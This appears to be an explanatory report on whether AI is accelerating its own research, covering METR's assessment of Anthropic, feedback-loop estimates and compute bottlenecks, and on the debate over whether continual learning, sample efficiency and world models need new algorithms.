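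The first outside check on the pace came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

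METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, methods and data must have caused all of it. If compute had previously contributed half of the progress, the contribution from methods and data would have had to triple for total progress to double. This fits poorly with the claim that progress moves in proportion to compute, but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic may have increased its compute for experiments faster than its compute for training.

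Outsiders can't look into this further, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. The public therefore has an estimate of the new rate but doesn't know whether it came from many small improvements or a few large ones. There is no comparable assessment for OpenAI.

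Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two findings are compatible because METR compared the present with the past and attributed only part of the difference to AI. METR estimated that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

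A more serious doubt is whether the acceleration will last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change in the rate, though he grants that the publicly released models alone could be read that way, with the jump at Claude Mythos. He may be right, but outsiders can't test the unreleased models. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even close observers had expected much less.

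### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers: the return to research (p/q), how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and how many points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

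They put the return to research at 1 and the gain in capability at 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they note that Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the required 15%, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

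A feedback loop below the threshold strength of 1 can still matter a great deal. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.56, so a 10% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 5.6%, then about 3.2%, and so on, for a total of roughly 23%. AI would then more than double the effect of each human discovery without runaway acceleration. Above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. If they improve twofold, the threshold rises to 24%. The available data therefore can't show which side of the threshold AI is on. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and expect the effect of each additional point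 to be rising.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and even if the process needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would surge, then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new architectures.

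METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and their returns fell much faster than the returns to human labour. The experiment covered only one task, and each agent's curve came from a single run, but it is more direct evidence about discovery than a count of lines of code.

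Algorithms that need scale may also limit what automated research can achieve. The usual rule multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000 under either rule. If automated researchers then make A a hundred times larger, capability rises to a million under the usual rule, but in the extreme case it stays at 10,000 until compute grows.

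The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests that the truth lies between the two. Automated research might then accumulate methods that become useful as more chips and power stations are built, which would make the results easier to forecast. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply of compute were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that work better in small training runs, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

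### Smoother arrivals or a different rate

Automated research could make progress more predictable by multiplying the number of attempts. If AI quadrupled the number of independent improvements, the relative spread of their total would halve. However, copies of the same model are likely to try similar ideas, so their results may be correlated. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.1, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 10,000 would only reduce the spread from 33% to 32%.

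The extra attempts may also yield mostly small improvements. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will make steady gains on benchmarks but remain less good at major breakthroughs, such as methods that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment. Small improvements would then arrive more smoothly, while large shifts would remain as irregular as before. They add that a system built for narrow optimisation might still find a major breakthrough by accident.

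So far there is more evidence that the rate of new algorithms has changed than that they now arrive more steadily. The past rate is therefore a less useful guide to the future, and the new rate is poorly known. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

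Counting major advances would be too slow a way to tell whether their rate had changed. At the illustrative rate of 0.23 a year, the chance of seeing none in five years is 32%. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 10%, so five years without a major advance would not rule out even a doubling.

Forecasters should be able to tell sooner from the pace of ordinary progress. If Anthropic's acceleration came from a one-off increase in research effort, the idea-production equation implies that most of the extra speed will fade, within about a year if p and q are near 1. If the pace stays doubled or keeps rising while compute of every kind grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery has changed and forecasters should give the older record much less weight. Smoothing would show up as successive models falling closer to the trend line, whatever its slope. If capability growth slows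 in step with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues predict, budgets will be the better guide.

None of these tests tracks large advances separately. To do that, companies would have to record each improvement they adopt, with its date, its size, the compute spent finding it, and whether a person or an AI system proposed it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish part of this, including the share of technical advances that AI produces. A full record would show whether small advances were becoming more common while large ones stayed as rare as before.

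## Which present weaknesses are said to need a new algorithm?

The rate of discovery matters most for abilities that present methods can't reach. A forecast of progress should be much lower if a new algorithm is necessary than if it would only speed up the work. Researchers disagree about whether one is necessary to fix three weaknesses of today's AI systems: they stop learning once released, they need far more practice than people do, and they are poor at predicting the physical world.

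### Learning after release

A language model's parameters stop changing when its developer releases it, so the model can use a user's correction only while the correction remains in the text it reads. Continual learning means improving with experience while keeping useful older abilities.

Developers can't simply train a network continuously, because it stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. Adjusting them for a new task overwrites what it learned earlier. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts such networks with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately while the neocortex changes slowly.

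Today's products therefore keep lessons outside the network, as notes, saved procedures or a record of past conversations. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both routes with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the parameters, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the update rule. In the systems tested so far, θ stays fixed and only s changes.

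A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on the same tasks with its past experience and again from a fresh start. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, some of which change halfway through. The learning score is

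gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 25% means that a system that would score 40 out of 100 from a fresh start scores 55, closing a quarter of the gap to 100. The best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt. Purpose-built memory systems did no better, and one gained 8.6% at twice the cost. Systems often kept relying on early conclusions that feedback had shown to be wrong. The researchers did not test any method that updates the parameters.

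*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks based on professional jobs. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of levels and finish about 24% of tasks, so these results show little sign of learning. But if later levels are harder, an agent could be learning and still pass them at a steady rate.

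A month later, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared agents that kept their experience with agents that started afresh on a series of small machine-learning problems. The experienced agents made faster progress, leading by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the usual half-hour limit. By the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five models still did better with experience. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

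Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. These results don't support his prediction, though they can't rule out better methods that companies have not released.

### Learning from little practice

Sample efficiency is the amount of data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. Driving is the usual example. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours its writer needed to qualify for a licence in Florida with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the student drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far on real roads. The comparison overstates the student's advantage, because the student had already spent years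 learning to see and move and wasn't expected to drive as safely as a commercial fleet.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a similar comparison for language. By his estimate, reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, a person reading 12 hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the training text of a typical large model. But he also argues that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than such a model. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* puts his figures at about 60 terabytes of text for a model and roughly 100 terabytes of visual data for a child.

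Children learn from far less language than models do, but they take in at least as much data if every byte that reaches the brain is counted. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so counting bytes probably overstates how much there is to learn from it. Without an agreed unit of data, nobody can say how large the gap in sample efficiency is, or whether it comes from a better learning method or richer data.

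The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 are a narrower but clearer measure, because they penalise wasted moves. Scores rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that models are getting much better at working out an unfamiliar game in a few moves. But these models had already been trained on far more text than any person could read.

### Predicting the physical world

A world model is a system's internal model of how its surroundings behave, which it can use to predict the results of an action. One way to test for a world model is to show a program videos in which objects behave normally or impossibly, for example by vanishing behind a screen, and ask which could really happen. On IntPhys 2, a test of this kind that Meta released in 2025, most models did about as well as guessing, while people were nearly perfect. Robots provide a more practical test, since a robot with a good world model should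 be able to handle unfamiliar objects.

LeCun thinks this weakness is the most important. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He thinks this is because predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

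### Necessary, or only helpful?

LeCun takes the strongest position. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in Paris on 16 September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" (in translation) to human-like intelligence.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compared them to a student who masters competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but who will probably have a less successful career than a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

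Patel had written that June that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem", which he did not expect anyone to solve within a few years. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued that human data was reaching its limits and that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

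These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. A forecaster who shares their doubt still can't tell which research to watch, and success with one proposal might leave the other weaknesses in place.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to join them in early 2026. In a talk quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he bet that there was "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer had improved on the LSTM. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling is not enough. But Altman predicted a large gain without saying that present methods would fail if it never came, so he was describing a shortcut, in the terms used earlier, and not the necessary discovery that LeCun describes. That February he had told Stanford students that those in their second year would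 graduate into a world with AGI, as The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports.

Sutskever suggests using value functions in reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, a model working on a long problem gets no training signal until it has finished. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, so the model can learn from a mistake much sooner. Sutskever thinks this would make training more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without it. He doesn't make that claim about poor generalisation, which he considers the fundamental problem.

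Altman later defended scaling, saying at Stanford that betting against it "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long failed to resolve, which he took to show that language models can produce new knowledge. He accepted that world models matter for robotics, and that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that continual learning may turn out to be easier than it looks, as other supposed obstacles did.

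The mathematical result is evidence against the critics' claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. It has little bearing on LeCun's argument, because he expects language models to do well in mathematics. Both men also have money at stake. Altman's company sells language models, and LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to build an alternative, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

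In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report fairly broad agreement that the present recipe is not enough for human-level AI. But they expect large research groups to add some of the missing parts, including continual learning, as "evolutions" of that recipe. They use "paradigm shift" only for something like a completely new architecture, and consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

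### Two designs under development

LeCun's proposal is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. A program hides part of a video, and one network converts the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the summary of the hidden part. Because training compares summaries instead of pixels, the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The main danger is that the first network learns to give every video the same summary. The predictions would then always be right but would carry no information about the video, so training needs a safeguard to prevent this.

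Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, has 1.2 billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of video. Its developers then added about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, the model predicts a summary of the result of each of many possible actions, and the robot takes the action whose summary is closest to the summary of a picture of the goal. Meta reported that robots using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were short and simple. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the training method but found current models brittle.

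Pathway, a smaller company, also focuses on reasoning but changes how the model does it. A Transformer-based reasoning model works through a problem by writing text, and each new word adds to what it has to store and reread. Pathway's BDH-CQ instead stores its intermediate work in fixed-size arrays of numbers and passes them through the same network repeatedly to refine the answer. Additional passes take more time but need no more memory.

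Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ solved almost 30% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 150 million parameters. Pathway, the company behind it, calculates that a small OpenAI model that scored slightly higher cost about 11 times as much to run. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, says he reproduced BDH-CQ's score. This makes the result credible, but it doesn't show that the design would work as a general language model or that its advantage would hold at larger sizes. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung had reported a higher score from a looping network with just 7 million parameters, but that network could only solve puzzles. Pathway plans a version of BDH-CQ with 600 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many, which would be a real test of the design.

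### How earlier claims turned out

People have said before that a particular weakness needed a new approach, and some of those weaknesses have since disappeared.

| Weakness | Suggested remedy | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing word meanings (GPT-3, 2020) | A model that reads in both directions | A larger model of the usual kind |
| Competition mathematics (MATH, 2021) | New algorithms | Technical text and voting, then reasoning training |
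| Everyday physics in words (LeCun, 2022) | Learning from more than text | Later language models |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-1, 2024) | New ideas | Reasoning models |

LeCun made his 2022 claim in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn this from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, so his example was wrong. But answering a question in words is easier than predicting what a camera will see, and the poor results on IntPhys 2 came three years after the interview.

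When the ARC Prize contest began in June 2024, its organisers said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored far higher on the ARC puzzles than earlier models had.

The table is biased against the sceptics because it includes only gaps that have closed. Catastrophic forgetting has lasted 37 years, while networks have grown from a few hundred parameters to hundreds of billions. The LSTM's trouble with long passages ended with a new architecture. But a claim that a weakness needs a discovery can also stay unrefuted for decades because it gives no date. Marcus correctly writes that scaling has not led to AGI, but companies are still scaling.

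Both sides can cite the last row of the table as evidence for their view. A reasoning model is still a Transformer that predicts the next token, and developers improved it by using more compute for reinforcement learning, so Altman's side can call it scaling. But a larger GPT-4o with no new training would probably have gained little on those puzzles, so the organisers can say they got the new idea they asked for. Sutskever finds the distinction "a little bit ambiguous" and asks whether finding a better way to use the same computers counts as scaling.

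The same dispute is likely to follow any success with world models. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among possible paradigm shifts, but then discuss learned world models as an evolution of present methods. To avoid the dispute, the two sides would have to agree beforehand which changes count as new. They could apply the earlier test of whether more spending on known methods would have been enough, which is one workable rule.

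### A test for continual learning

The gain score makes such an agreement possible for continual learning. Researchers would take several models trained with the same recipe but very different amounts of compute. They would give each model its full history and no other memory, then measure its gain on newly written tasks. If gain rose steadily with compute, scale would be closing the gap, and a forecaster could extrapolate the trend. If total scores rose but gain stayed flat, larger models would know more at the start without learning more from experience.

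The published results allow only a rough version of this comparison, and they don't support the case for scale. With full history in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, while Sonnet 4.6, which cost less to run, gained 25.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. The difference between the two Claude models is barely larger than the margin of error, and outsiders don't know how training differed within either pair. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so if gain rose by two points with every tenfold increase in compute, researchers would need models spanning a thousandfold range of compute to detect the trend.

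They would also need longer series of tasks. Asawa and colleagues used tens of tasks at a time, whereas an employee learns from thousands, and a record of thousands of tasks would not fit in a prompt. Suppose that gain stopped growing in both small and large models once the history outgrew the prompt, and that a longer prompt only delayed this. Then more training compute would not be closing the gap. If another system kept improving beyond that point by updating its parameters, without losing its older skills, the earlier models would have been missing a method.
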